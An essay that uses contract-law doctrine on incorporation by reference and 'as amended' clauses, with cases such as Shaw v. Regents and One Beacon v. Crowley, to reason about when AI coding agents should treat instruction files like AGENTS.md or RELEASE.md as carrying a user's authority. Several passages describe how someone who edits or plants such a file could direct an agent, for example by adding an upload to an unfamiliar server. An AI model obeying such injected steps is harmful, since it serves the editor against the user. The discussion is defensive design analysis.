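# Incorporation by Reference and "As Amended" Clauses as a Model for AI Instruction Files

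## What incorporation by reference is and why it bears on instruction files

Incorporation by reference means making a separate document part of a contract or other instrument by mentioning it instead of copying it in. A building contract may provide that the architect's drawings form part of it. An order form may apply the seller's standard terms, which are in a booklet or on a website that the buyer may never open. American federal agencies also give legal force to privately written safety standards by naming them in a regulation. The technique saves copying, but anyone who signs without reading the document mentioned can be bound by text they have never seen. Courts have therefore developed rules on when a mention is enough to incorporate a document.

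People now instruct AI agents in much the same way. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as able to inspect a repository (the files that make up a software project), modify its source code, run tests and open pull requests (proposed changes to the project) with limited human intervention. People who want such an agent to do a job the project's way rarely type out the whole procedure, and instead write "follow the steps in this file".

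### Instruction files and the force of their text

An instruction file is a document, such as AGENTS.md or a project guide, that sets out how an AI agent should do its work. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that a coding agent can learn a lot from code but cannot reliably infer the local knowledge behind it. One of the guide's examples is Kubo, a project in the Go programming language. Kubo's AGENTS.md directs agents to build the program with "make build" instead of Go's own "go build". An experienced Go programmer could reasonably choose "go build", but it would be the wrong choice because it leaves out settings that the project's build script supplies.

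Instruction files are common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular and active repositories on GitHub, the main public host for software projects, and found an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, the share was 59.6%. The median project's instructions were 818 words long, and nearly all projects' instructions contained at least one rule. Kearns reports a study by Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues in which agents generally followed the specific instructions in such files, although the files did not significantly improve how often the agents succeeded. Whoever controls the text therefore has real influence over what the agent does.

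That matters because an agent receives nearly everything as text, including the user's request, web pages, test output and strangers' comments on bug reports. Plenty of that text is phrased as commands, and an agent that obeyed them all would take orders from anyone who could get text in front of it. Developers therefore sort instructions by source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI itself, developers and users as sources, and gives each instruction an authority level. A principal is generally the person or organisation whose instructions an AI agent should follow. Anthropic uses the term for the parties its model Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users.

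Text that doesn't come from one of an agent's principals is normally information, not a command. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, such text gains authority only if a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it. "Follow the steps in this file" looks like such an instruction. The file then has delegated authority, which means it has force only because someone with authority told the agent to follow it. The question is when a document that a principal points to carries the principal's authority. Courts have been answering a very similar question about contracts for well over a century.

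### What courts ask before a document binds

California's test for incorporation by reference has three parts. First, the reference must be "clear and unequivocal". Second, someone must call it to the other party's attention, and that party must consent to it. Third, the terms of the other document must be "known or easily available to the contracting parties". In *Shaw v. Regents of University of California* (1997), a dispute over a professor's share of patent royalties, Justice Scotland took this test from a 1967 decision, which had copied it from an older case.

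A contract can meet this test without the word "incorporates", as long as its wording guides the reader to the other document. The other document does not have to be a contract either. California courts had already allowed contracts to incorporate the rules of the New York Stock Exchange and the bylaws of a realtors' association. The consent required is what lawyers call assent, which means agreement to a term, shown by words or conduct. Assent is judged by how those words or conduct would reasonably be understood, not by what a party privately intended and never expressed.

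The 1967 decision in *Williams Constr. Co. v. Standard-Pacific Corp* shows how little reading the third condition requires. A construction company bought a 2,000-acre ranch from a savings and loan association for $700,000, borrowing $665,000 of that from the seller. Under the agreement, the deed of trust, which secured the loan on the land, was to be on the lender's standard form. A clause in that form made the whole debt due if the buyer sold any part of the ranch. Nobody had discussed the clause, and the buyer's experienced lawyer may not have had that portion of the deed. The trial court treated the clause as a mutual mistake. Judge Lazar disagreed because the form was readily available to the lawyer and she alone was at fault for not knowing its contents.

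Lazar did limit the clause. The parties had specifically added a right to release parcels from the deed, and that provision prevailed where it conflicted with the printed words "any part". Kearns gives a similar order of priority for software, in which a user's explicit instructions override the guidance in the repository.

English courts start from notice, meaning what a party was told, or could reasonably have been expected to see, about a term or a change. They have three requirements. First, the notice must come before or at the time of the contract. In *Olley v Marlborough Court Hotel* (1949), a thief took a guest's fur coat, and the hotel relied on a disclaimer posted inside her bedroom door. The disclaimer came too late because she had made her contract at the reception desk before she saw the room. Second, the terms must be in a document that people would expect to be contractual.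 In *Chapelton v Barry Urban District Council* (1940), the receipt for a hired deckchair was not such a document. Third, the party relying on the terms must have taken reasonable steps to bring them to the other side's attention. Since *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), it has not mattered whether the other side read them. A person who signs a contractual document is bound by it even without having read it.

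The English cases allow a chain of references. In *Thompson v London, Midland and Scottish Railway* (1930), the front of a ticket referred the passenger to the back, which referred her to the company's timetables, which contained the conditions. The Court of Appeal upheld the conditions, although the passenger could not read and her niece had bought the ticket for her. Software repositories often contain similar chains. Of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's census with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md (the file that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads), 1,540 use CLAUDE.md mainly to direct the agent to AGENTS.md.

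The English list is stricter than the Californian one about timing and the kind of document, but less strict about how clearly the contract must refer to the terms. Neither list requires anyone to have read the terms.

### Fixed and moving references

Neither list specifies which version of the document is incorporated. A fixed reference incorporates the document as it stood at a stated time, without later changes. A moving reference incorporates the document as it stands when someone applies it, and drafters usually signal this with "as amended" or "as in effect from time to time".

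Careful drafters make the choice explicit. An Illinois rule headed *Incorporation by Reference* adopts federal regulations and outside standards "as of the date specified" and excludes "any later amendments or editions". In California, the Petaluma Municipal Code's *Changes in law* (2013) instead provides that a reference to a law in the relevant chapter "includes any subsequent amendment or superseding provision". That wording is broader than "as amended" alone because it also covers a law that replaces the named one.

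When a drafter doesn't say whether a reference includes later amendments, readers need a default. Under the reference canon, a convention for American statutes, a reference to some general law includes later amendments, but a reference to a specific law does not. Hartnett (2025), in *Repairing the Reference Canon*, calls moving references "dynamic" and fixed ones "static". He wants to drop the distinction between general and specific law and read every reference to the United States Code and the Federal Rules as moving. He argues that a canon of this sort is justifiable only if it matches how the people who write and read the text ordinarily understand it.

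He writes about legislation, so his argument doesn't settle how to read a contract, let alone a message to a coding agent. But his objection applies fairly well to such messages. Under the canon, "follow RELEASE.md" would be a fixed reference because it names one specific document, while "follow our release process" would probably be a moving one. Yet people who type these two instructions probably don't mean such different things.

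Moving references have a drawback that their convenience tends to hide. In *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, Dorf (2008) writes about legislatures that adopt another jurisdiction's law together with its future changes. Dorf grants that this practice saves lawmaking resources, can lead to better rules and can solve collective action problems. But it also delegates lawmaking power, because domestic law changes automatically whenever the foreign law does.

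### Who corresponds to whom: the RELEASE.md example

On Monday a user tells a coding agent "prepare the release following RELEASE.md". RELEASE.md is a file in the project's repository that lists the steps for publishing a new version of the software: run the tests, raise the version number, write up the changes, and build the package. Other people can edit it. By the time the agent starts the job on Wednesday, somebody has added a step to upload the package to a second server.

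The user is the principal and corresponds to the contracting party whose assent is in question. The person who added the step is an editor, meaning anyone who can change a document that a principal has pointed to. The editor corresponds to the drafter of the standard terms. The agent corresponds to the judge, because it must decide from the user's sentence and the file whether the user, by writing that sentence, assented to the file's contents.

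The analogy is imperfect, and none of the judges above had software in mind. The drafter of standard terms usually wants something from the other side, but most editors of a release guide are presumably colleagues who want the same thing as the user. Some edits don't come from a person at all. In 93 of the 5,998 projects whose instructions Zarzycki analysed, a framework or tool had written a block of text into the file. A judge also rules after a dispute has begun, whereas the agent decides before anything has happened and can ask the user.

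The user is the party that needs notice, even though the agent reads the terms and acts on them, because notice protects the person who has to live with the terms. The agent made no bargain and has nothing at stake in the release. If the second server belongs to a stranger, the user's project suffers, and the user's customers may suffer too.

The coding agent's reading of RELEASE.md should not count as the user's, even though in the law of human agents, notice to a representative often counts as notice to the person represented. The construction company in *Williams* had to accept what its lawyer could have read, and the passenger in *Thompson* was bound by a ticket that her niece had bought. The best reason for treating the coding agent differently is that the lawyer and the niece were there to make the contract, while the coding agent is trying to establish what the user has already authorised.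 If its own reading counted as notice to the user, every file it opened would satisfy the condition, including one planted by an outsider.

Monday's text passes both sets of tests without much trouble. The user named the file, anyone could open it in the repository, and readers would expect a release guide to contain release steps. The user is also easier to bind than most customers. In the contract cases, one side usually drafts the reference and the other side has to notice it. Here the user wrote the reference, so there is little left to prove about whether they noticed it or consented to the reference itself.

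That advantage disappears when the user didn't point to the file. Someone who downloads a stranger's project, starts Claude Code and types "fix this bug" may not know that the project contains a CLAUDE.md. Vaguer wording causes a different problem. Shanto and colleagues describe Dawarich, a location-tracking application whose AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires Biome. A user of that repository who wrote "follow the project's instructions" would not have made a clear and unequivocal reference to either file. Of 386 pairs of corresponding sections that the researchers compared by hand, 16.1% gave divergent guidance.

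It is harder to decide whether the user's sentence covers Wednesday's text, because the sentence gives no date. The purpose of the file favours a moving reference. Kearns says that an AGENTS.md should change with the repository. When a project switches to a different build tool, the commands have to change too, and a release prepared on Wednesday from Monday's commands might fail. Users also have reason to expect edits, since Zarzycki found that projects had edited 81.8% of their instruction sets after creating them. Shanto and colleagues found less editing, with only one recorded modification for 40.4% of their files, but their histories came from a dataset of pull requests submitted by coding agents, which probably misses changes that people made directly.

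On the other side, Dorf's point about delegation applies at a much smaller scale. If the sentence is a moving reference without limits, anyone who can edit RELEASE.md can give the agent orders in the user's name until the job is done. A user might welcome a corrected build command but be appalled by an upload to an unfamiliar server, and both would arrive as edits to the same file.

Small differences in the facts could change the answer. RELEASE.md might be a page on a website, or the user might have had Monday's text open while writing the instruction. Someone might have told the user about the edit on Tuesday. An outside body might maintain the file for hundreds of projects, or the new step might have nothing to do with releases.

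## Two contracts that pointed to a web page: Affinity Internet and One Beacon

Businesses that keep their standard terms online often give only a web address for them in their contracts. Two American appeal courts reached opposite results on this practice. In 2006 a Florida court refused to bind a customer to the terms on such a page, and in 2011 a federal court bound a ship repairer to terms that nobody at the company had ever opened. Neither contract used the word "incorporated", so both courts had to decide what effect a looser phrase had. An AI agent must do the same with a short instruction from a user.

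### "Subject to" in Florida

Consolidated Credit Counseling Services bought web hosting from Affinity Internet, which traded as SkyNetWEB. Their contract was "subject to all of SkyNetWEB's terms, conditions, user and acceptable use policies" at a stated web address. When Consolidated sued for breach of contract and fraud, Affinity asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge. The arbitration clause was in paragraph seventeen of the online user agreement, not in the contract itself.

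Affinity's vice-president swore that the user agreement was at one web address, but the contract gave a different one. Affinity had not attached the user agreement to the contract and had never given Consolidated a copy. The trial judge refused to order arbitration, and Judge Shahood (2006) upheld that refusal in *Affinity Internet v. Consolidated Credit*.

Shahood started from an earlier Florida ruling that a "mere reference to another document" does not incorporate it, particularly where the contract does not state that it is "subject to" that document. Affinity's contract did state this, but Shahood still found the phrase insufficient. The opinion relied on a building subcontract case in which the court had read "subject to" as usually marking a condition on one party's duty, not a promise by the other. For example, someone who agrees to buy a house "subject to survey" makes the purchase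 depend on the survey but does not promise to do whatever the surveyor writes.

Ken Adams, who teaches contract drafting, thinks the court may have been too fussy. In Adams Drafting's *Language to Use When Making an Ancillary Document Part of a Contract*, he argues that if the phrase did not bring in the user agreement, it is hard to say what else it was for. He still advises drafters to avoid "subject to", because it means "subordinate to". He would instead write that the user agreement "constitutes part of this agreement". With the right wording, he thinks, it shouldn't matter whether anyone delivered a paper copy.

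Adams is more persuasive about the phrase, because a customer who read that sentence would almost certainly have understood that the policies applied. The decision is easier to defend on Shahood's other ground, that a contract must sufficiently describe the document it refers to. A list of "terms, conditions, user and acceptable use policies" could cover several documents, and Affinity's evidence gave a different location for the relevant one than its contract did.

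Later decisions of the same court, the Florida District Court of Appeal, fit that explanation. In *BGT Group, Inc. v. Tradewinds Engine Services, LLC*, the court treated *Affinity* as a case of insufficient description and refused to incorporate terms that the seller had described even less fully and had produced only after a dispute arose. By contrast, the contract in *Kaye v. MacAri Bldg. & Design, Inc* (2007) named an industry standard by its publisher, document number and edition, and the standard's arbitration clause bound even someone who had not signed. In *Shelby Homes at Millstone, Inc. v. DaSilva*, a clause on where to sue took effect because the contract expressly named the "Builders Agreement Standard Provisions" that contained it.

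### "In accordance with" at the Fifth Circuit

In March 2007 Crowley Marine Services discussed repairs to one of its barges with Tubal-Cain Marine Services, a ship repair company in Port Arthur, Texas. Crowley then mailed Tubal-Cain a repair service order. Crowley stated in capitals on the first page that it issued the order "in accordance with the purchase order terms & conditions" on its website, under "Documents & Forms", unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing. Neither company signed the order.

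An electrician working for a subcontractor later sued both companies, alleging that an electric shock and a fall on the barge had disabled him. Crowley demanded that Tubal-Cain cover its losses from the lawsuit. Crowley's online terms required contractors to cover such losses even if its negligence alone caused the injury.

The notice looked like a web address but did not work as one. To find the terms, a reader had to open Crowley's home page, choose "Documents & Forms", pick "Vendor Relations" from a menu and then select the terms, which appeared in roughly four-point type. Eddie Van Huis, Tubal-Cain's president, never tried to find them. He normally reviewed contracts with the company's lawyer and accountant, but he thought these orders merely confirmed what the parties had already agreed orally.

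Judge King (2011), in *One Beacon Insurance Company v. Crowley Marine Services, Inc*, held that the terms bound Tubal-Cain. She asked whether the company had reasonable notice of the terms and had shown assent to them. Crowley had hired Tubal-Cain for eight jobs in the previous year and had put the same notice on every order. The terms had not moved or changed, and Van Huis admitted that he understood the notice and could have opened the terms at any time. Tubal-Cain showed its assent by accepting the orders without objecting. King granted that Crowley could have given clearer directions, but the law required only reasonable notice.

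She had to distinguish an earlier case, *Orduna v. Zen-Noh Grain* (1990). A shipowner's agent had signed an application for a berth, certifying that the owner was "subject to all applicable tariffs, rules, and regulations" of three bodies and had received and read copies. Despite this certification, the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a clause from a dock tariff because the application did not identify the tariff by date or number and the shipowner had never received it.

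### Whether the words, the parties or the law made the difference

The two phrases explain little of the difference. "In accordance with" is no clearer a promise than "subject to", and the berth application in *Orduna* also used "subject to". King distinguished *Orduna* because the application did not make clear that the dock tariff applied, did not identify the tariff and did not come with a copy. She did not reject the phrase itself, and would probably have reached the same result if Crowley's notice had used it.

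Still, Shahood is not alone in distrusting "subject to". Iowa State University describes a flooring order that was "subject to" the seller's "terms of sale", which were on its website. The buyers sued after wood-boring insects infested their home, and the court refused to treat the arbitration requirement in those terms as part of the contract.

The two courts applied different law, but that doesn't explain the different results. Ship repair contracts come under maritime law, which federal judges have developed separately from state law. King pointed out that maritime law generally follows ordinary contract law, and she relied on several decisions about websites that had nothing to do with ships. Maritime law helped Crowley in one way, because it allows an order sent after an oral agreement to add terms if the parties have a history of dealing on them. But it also required "specific and conspicuous"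 notice of a term that made another company pay for Crowley's negligence, which made Crowley's case harder.

The parties' history matters more. Consolidated and Tubal-Cain were both businesses, but Tubal-Cain had received the same notice on eight earlier jobs, while Shahood mentioned no earlier dealings between Affinity and Consolidated. Shahood looked for assent in contract language that showed an intention to be bound, while King considered what a sensible business would have noticed and how Tubal-Cain behaved, so the earlier jobs mattered a good deal. She was also reviewing a trial judge's findings of fact, including a finding that the website was easy to navigate, which Tubal-Cain had not adequately challenged.

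*One Beacon* is closer to the usual American result. According to SC Lawyer's *Caught in the Web* (2015), decisions varied, but most courts enforced online terms when a separate written contract incorporated them.

### Adopting a document and mentioning it

A contract can refer to a document without making it binding. *Northrop Grumman Info. Tech., Inc. v. United States* (Chief Judge Michel, 2008) concerned Logicon, a company that leased software to the US Army through an existing Air Force contract. Before the lease began, Logicon drafted a "Letter of Essential Need" describing the software as "essential" to certain Army computer systems. An Army employee signed it, apparently relying on a sales presentation. The software then performed badly in tests, and the Army declined to renew the lease. The company, by then part of Northrop Grumman, sued for $570,000, arguing that the letter was a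 binding promise that the software was essential.

The letter could bind the government only if the lease terms incorporated it. Those terms stated that the government had provided "required information relative to the essential use of the software" to persuade Logicon to sign. Michel held that a contract must identify the outside document precisely and make clear that it refers to the document to incorporate it, "rather than merely to acknowledge that the referenced material is relevant". The lease terms did neither, because the "required information" could have been the letter or any number of other communications, and a statement that someone supplied information is not an agreement to be bound by it.

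Michel did not insist on "magic words", but he noticed that the lease terms began with a statement that they were "hereby incorporated by reference". The drafters knew the phrase and had not used it for the letter. He also drew on an earlier case in which his court had considered a loan agreement that was "subject to" a federal agency's present and future regulations. The court had refused to read that clause as making all of the agency's regulations terms of the contract, which gives some support to Shahood's view of "subject to".

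In a more recent case, both sides agreed that the contract identified the document and disputed only whether it adopted the document's terms. Beacon Point Associates leased a surgical navigation system to a veterans' hospital in Atlanta, and its quote required the government to renew the lease if it had the money. The order that both sides signed cited the quote by number and date, and stated that the offer "is accepted as to items:", followed by a blank. Judge Hughes (2025), in *Beacon Point Associates LLC v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, held that this wording did not make the renewal term part of the contract. Beacon Point's representative had written in an email that the quote "needs to be part of the contract", but Hughes considered only the contract's language.

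However, fairly ordinary wording can be enough to incorporate terms. Hughes (2022), in *CSI Aviation, Inc. v. DHS*, considered a claim for about $40 million in flight cancellation charges. The contract said that the company's own terms "will apply to all operations and are included for reference". Hughes held that the contract adopted the terms because "will apply" gave them effect. The words "included for reference" would probably not have been enough alone.

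An agent reading a user's instruction should draw the same distinction, but it shouldn't copy the court's refusal to look at emails. A court has reasons to hold businesses to the document they signed, whereas an agent is trying to find out what the user wants. If the user wrote ten minutes earlier that the release guide "is how we do it here", the agent should take that into account.

### Identifying a document that nobody has read

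Identifying the document matters most when the other party has never seen it. In the New York Appellate Division's *Eshaghpour v Zepsa Indus., Inc* (2019), a man hired a company to install woodwork in apartments that his wife owned. He signed a front page accepting the conditions "above and on the back of this proposal". The agreement he received had 29 consecutively numbered pages, each signed by both parties, but it did not include the company's printed terms, which required customers to bring any lawsuit in North Carolina.

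The numbering counted against the company because, with no gap in the sequence, the customer had no reason to ask for anything else. The judges held that a contract must identify outside material "beyond all reasonable doubt", and that an indirect mention of a terms page not otherwise identified did not meet that standard.

A Texas signer with a similar complaint lost. SCOTXblog's *A forum-selection clause can be enforced even if it's on a page* describes how Scott Riddell initialled three pages of a four-page contract and denied seeing the first page, which limited where he could sue. The Texas Supreme Court bound him to it because the other three pages referred to the missing one, which should have alerted him. Together, the cases suggest that a signer must look for missing pages only if there are signs that the document is incomplete.

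In *RTS Shearing v. BNI Coal* (Tufte, 2021), BNI, which ran a coal mine in North Dakota, used two one-page purchase orders to hire RTS to crush rock. Each stated in bold type that BNI's "Standard Terms & Conditions apply" and invited the reader to contact BNI for a copy. RTS never asked for one. It did some of the work and was paid the $432,800 it billed. When RTS wanted to finish the job, BNI cancelled the rest under a clause in those terms.

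RTS argued that no document called "Standard Terms & Conditions" existed, since BNI's form was titled "Terms and Conditions of Contract". Justice Tufte thought the difference didn't matter because a reader could still tell which document the orders referred to. RTS could not claim surprise after ignoring a bold line on a single page, and it had assented by doing the work and taking payment. Tufte contrasted the case with *Dakota Foundry* (2013), in which a seller's quote referred to attached terms of sale, but the only attachment with a similar name was a different document. The buyer was not bound by the arbitration clause in the terms the seller had meant to attach.

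The purchase orders show that a reference needs little more than the name of one document and instructions for getting it. Both parties were also businesses. Tufte quoted West Virginia's highest court as observing that decisions binding people to documents they never received have typically involved experienced companies.

### Terms with no reference at all

Terms can also become part of a contract that doesn't mention them. In June 1970, Ipswich Plant Hire urgently needed a crane and arranged by telephone to hire one from British Crane Hire. The crane arrived before the printed form, which required the hirer to pay for recovering the crane if it got stuck. The crane sank into a marsh before Ipswich had signed the form.

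In *British Crane Hire v Ipswich Plant Hire* (1973), Lord Denning held that Ipswich had to pay. The two companies had done business twice in 1969, but he relied less on those dealings than on "the common understanding which is to be derived from the conduct of the parties". Both companies hired out heavy machinery. Ipswich knew that firms in the trade always imposed conditions and roughly what they were, and it used similar ones when hiring out its own machinery. British Crane could therefore conclude that Ipswich was accepting the usual terms when it asked for a crane in a hurry.

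Denning contrasted the case with *Hollier v Rambler Motors* (1972), in which a private car owner had signed a garage's form three or four times over five years. The court there did not treat the form's conditions as part of a later oral agreement. The car owner had seen the form more often than Ipswich had seen British Crane's, but he didn't belong to a trade in which everyone worked on such terms.

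By analogy, a developer who maintains a project's AGENTS.md and tells an agent to "prepare the release" has probably accepted the project's usual procedure, even without mentioning the file, because the developer knows roughly what it contains and that the agent will read it. Someone who downloaded the project an hour ago and gives the same instruction has no such understanding. The agent can still use the file to learn how the project works, but it should not treat a surprising step in it as something that user wants.

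### Four instructions to an agent

Users choose their words less carefully than people who draft contracts, so King's approach suits an agent better than Shahood's. An agent following King would treat the wording as evidence of what the user meant and read it with everything else it knows. It can then get fairly clear answers for the instructions users are likely to type by asking whether the user adopted a document or only mentioned it, and whether the user identified one document or could have meant several.

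"Follow RELEASE.md" makes the file's contents part of the user's instructions. It meets both parts of Michel's test because the verb adopts the contents and the name identifies the document. If the repository has no RELEASE.md but has a RELEASING.md that clearly serves the same purpose, Tufte's reasoning supports using it, and the agent can mention the difference when it reports back. The agent should ask the user if two folders each contain a RELEASE.md with different steps, or if there is no release guide at all. In a separate opinion published by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023), a justice wrote that nobody can assent to something that does not exist. An agent that wrote its own guide and then followed it would be attributing its own ideas to the user.

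"See RELEASE.md" normally points to the file as information without clearly adopting its terms. The Dallas Appellate Blog's *Bob Montgomery Chevrolet, Inc. v. Dent Zone Companies* (2013) reports a similar contract, in which a Texas company's unclear reference to a web page did not incorporate a clause about where to sue. Context can strengthen "see", though. A colleague told to "prepare the release, see RELEASE.md" would assume that the file gave the expected method, and an agent should do the same for ordinary steps such as running the tests. The agent should ask before an unexpected step that the request would not otherwise cover, such as the upload to a second server, because the user has only ordered it to prepare the release. If the user had written "follow" instead, the agent could at least argue that the order included whatever the file required.

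A user who writes "RELEASE.md may help" is also offering the file as information, and context is much less likely to change that. The user has acknowledged that the document is relevant, which Michel distinguished from incorporating it, and has left the agent to judge how useful it is. The agent may skip a step that no longer makes sense. It should not upload anything to a new server because of a line in a file that the user only thought might be useful.

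In most repositories, an agent told to "do what the guides say" should ask which guides are meant. The instruction is as much a command as "follow", but it doesn't identify the documents to obey, which was also the problem with the tariffs in *Orduna*. A Texas shipping dispute, *In re Freightquote.com* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2019), shows how far a reader might go to fill such a gap. A bill of lading, the document that records a shipment, referred to the terms of "the Organization" without defining the word. Freightquote tried to enforce its own terms, but the trial court refused, and the shipper argued on appeal that the bill had not incorporated them. A dissenting appeals judge would have reversed the refusal because Freightquote was the only organisation the word could logically mean.

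The dissent's method is reasonable for an agent when it leaves only one candidate. If the project has a single guide and it covers releases, the agent can treat "the guides" as a loose reference to it and continue. If there is a release guide, a contributor guide and an old wiki page with different steps, the agent would be guessing which one was meant, and the user can tell it in a few words.

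## Which version counts: Shaw v. Regents of the University of California

An agent that has found the right document still has to decide which version to follow. The California test that Justice Scotland applied in *Shaw* has no condition about versions, but the case depended on which version applied. Nobody doubted which document the parties meant, but they disagreed about whether the University of California owed a professor the royalties in the patent policy it gave him in 1986 or the lower royalties in the version in force when he reported his inventions in 1992.

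### One sheet of paper and six strawberries

Douglas Shaw joined the Davis campus to teach and do research on growing fruit, and later concentrated on strawberry genetics. On February 25, 1986, he signed a single two-sided sheet. Half a page was an oath of allegiance, and another half page was a patent agreement. In the agreement, he promised to report any potentially patentable invention he made at work and to transfer his rights in it to the University if the University wanted a patent. The rest of the sheet was the University's patent policy, which gave inventors 50% of net royalties.

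The agreement named no percentage. It directed Shaw to read the policy "on reverse side and above", and recorded that he was not waiving his right to a share of royalties "as set forth in" that policy. He apparently didn't get the latest edition. The passages Scotland quoted differ in wording from the policy that the University of California (1985) had put into effect three months earlier, so the University was probably still using older forms. Both editions set the share at 50%, so nobody had to choose between them.

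In 1989 the University announced that it planned to pay inventors less. Shaw wrote to object that a new policy should not apply to people who had signed under the existing one. In April 1990 the University still replaced the flat 50% with a percentage that fell as an invention earned more. Its president explained that a public institution should aim to support further research rather than "the highest earnings for individual inventors".

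In December 1992 Shaw and two other professors reported six new strawberry cultivars, or cultivated varieties. The University replied that the policy in force when they were reported would govern them. It sent Shaw a form transferring his rights in return for the benefits in the policy "revised effective April 16, 1990", and he refused to sign. The University then changed those words to "the applicable University of California Patent Policy", which didn't settle which policy applied, so both sides could still make their arguments.

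Shaw sued for a ruling that his agreement entitled him to 50%. The facts were not in dispute, so the trial judge decided for him without a trial, holding that the 1990 revision could not change the agreement because he had objected to it. The appeal court upheld the decision on October 2, 1997, in *Shaw v. The Regents of the University of California*, but Scotland's reasoning did not depend on the objection.

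### What the choice of version was worth

Under the University of California's *UC Patent Policy* (1990), inventors received 50% of the first $100,000 of net royalties, 35% of the next $400,000 and 20% of anything beyond that. "Net" meant after the University had deducted its patenting costs and 15% for administration. The earlier policy had the same deductions, so they make no difference to the comparison. If a single invention brought in $1,000,000 of net royalties over its life, its inventors would have received these amounts:

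| Net royalties | Flat 50% | 1990 scale |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Next $400,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Remaining $500,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $290,000 |

The revision would have cost the inventors $210,000. Inventors shared the money equally unless they had agreed otherwise, so Shaw's third would have fallen from about $166,667 to about $96,667.

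The loss depended heavily on how the income was spread across inventions, because the scale applied to each invention separately and the patent agreement treated a patentable plant as an invention. If the six cultivars had earned the same $1,000,000 in equal parts, the inventors would have received $440,000 under the 1990 scale, only $60,000 less than before. Inventors of a variety that never earned more than $100,000 would have received the same amount under both policies, so the revision mainly affected the inventors of very successful products.

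### Why the University lost

The University argued that the policy was not a contract, but a document doesn't have to be one for a contract to incorporate it.

The University had a better argument about personnel policies. Employers routinely change their rules on matters like expenses and leave, and few employees expect the handbook from their first day to apply until they retire. The University argued that it could likewise change its patent policy if it gave advance notice. Scotland agreed that it could revise the policy, but not for Shaw, because it had promised him 50% in a written agreement. What the policy would have been without that agreement was "immaterial". The University could therefore adopt a new policy for its staff in general while Shaw kept the old terms.

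The University made two further arguments based on its position as a public body. It said that statute governed Shaw's employment, so he had no contractual right to keep any particular terms. Scotland replied that the employees in the cases the University cited had no written contracts, and that a public employer that chooses to make one cannot later stop the employee from enforcing it. The University also wanted the court to review its revision as an administrative decision, which would stand unless it was arbitrary or had no supporting evidence. But Shaw was asking the court to interpret his existing contract, not to overturn the revision.

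The University also said that it had never intended to incorporate the policy. Scotland considered only the "objective" intent shown by the words of the agreement, and nothing in them suggested the intent that the University now claimed. This rule is fair to both sides because Shaw could read the form but couldn't know what its drafters privately intended. If their private intent had counted, the University could have escaped its promise by describing that intent years later.

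These answers don't quite settle which version of the policy applies. The parties could have incorporated the policy and still have meant the policy as amended. Scotland covered this step quickly, concluding that the agreement's references were so direct that the parties must have intended to incorporate the policy's "then-existing terms". He had explained earlier that a court looks for what the parties intended when they made the contract, and in 1986 the only percentage in front of them was 50. He also quoted, in a footnote and without comment, a sentence reserving the University's right to change the policy, which the University added to its form in 1990 but could have included in 1986.

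The result fits a default that the California Supreme Court had described in *Swenson v. File* (1970). Laws that already apply when people make an agreement become part of it even if the agreement doesn't mention them. Laws passed later ordinarily become part of it only if its language clearly shows that the parties wanted them to. The default for contracts is therefore a fixed reference, whereas Hartnett wants readers to presume a moving one when a statute refers to the United States Code.

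Both defaults can be right. A legislature that refers to its own code usually wants its laws to stay consistent as the code changes. A party to a contract gives something up for particular terms, which are worth much less if the other side can rewrite them. Shaw had promised to hand over future patents. If the University could reduce his share whenever it liked, the "50 percent" would have described its current practice without committing it to pay him that share.

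*Shaw* is still a fairly easy case for a fixed reference. The policy was on the sheet that Shaw signed, and the University, which wanted to apply the new version, had written that version and stood to gain from it. Scotland repeated an older court's warning that each case must be decided on its own facts. If the form had only mentioned "the University's patent policy" and left Shaw to look it up, the argument for a moving reference would have been stronger.

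### Choosing the moment that fixes the version

The sentence in the 1990 form gave the University a right to change the policy, including the inventor's percentage, "at any time". It did not establish which version governed a particular invention. A professor might have an idea in one year, report it in the next and receive royalties for another fifteen. Read literally, the sentence might even have let the University cut the inventor's share on an invention that was already earning money.

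The University's practice was narrower than that. In May 1997, UC San Diego's *Proposal for Revision to the Patent Policy* (1997) told staff that the royalty formula in effect when they reported an invention applied to it, as the University had told Shaw in 1992. That October, the University included the rule in a new form for signature, the *State Oath of Allegiance, Patent Policy, and Patent Acknowledgment* (1997). Signers acknowledged that the University could change the policy "from time to time" and that the policy in effect "at the time an invention is disclosed" would govern the royalties.

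This is a moving reference that becomes fixed for each invention when the inventor reports it. The University can change what it will pay until then but not afterwards, so the inventor knows the formula before signing over the patent. The date of the report is also easy to prove because the report goes to a University office.

The weakness of a cutoff based on the reporting date is that inventors largely control when they report. The May proposal would pay 35% on inventions reported from October 1, 1997, but return everything reported before then to the 50% policy. Anyone with an unreported invention therefore had a good reason to report it before October. The form required inventors to report promptly, which limits delay but doesn't stop them from rushing to report before the cutoff.

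Yale's 1988 policy instead covered inventions "made on or after June, 1988", whatever the date of the report. The two dates differed in *Fenn v. Yale University* (2003), a case in the US District Court for the District of Connecticut. John Fenn, a chemist at Yale, made an important invention for measuring the masses of molecules before June 1988 but did not submit his report until April 1989. The 1988 policy therefore did not cover the invention, though it would have under California's rule. An inventor cannot easily change the date of an invention to suit a new policy, but that date may be harder to prove than the date of a form.

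Fenn had also objected in writing when Yale planned in 1984 to cut the inventor's share of royalties from 50% to 30% of the first $200,000 and 20% of the rest. Unlike the policy on Shaw's form, Yale's policy since 1975 had expressly been "subject to revocation or amendment" at any time, and Fenn conceded that the 1975 policy bound him. Judge Droney found that the lower rates became Yale's policy shortly after Fenn's letter. It is a separate question whether people agree to a change by continuing to work after they receive notice of it.

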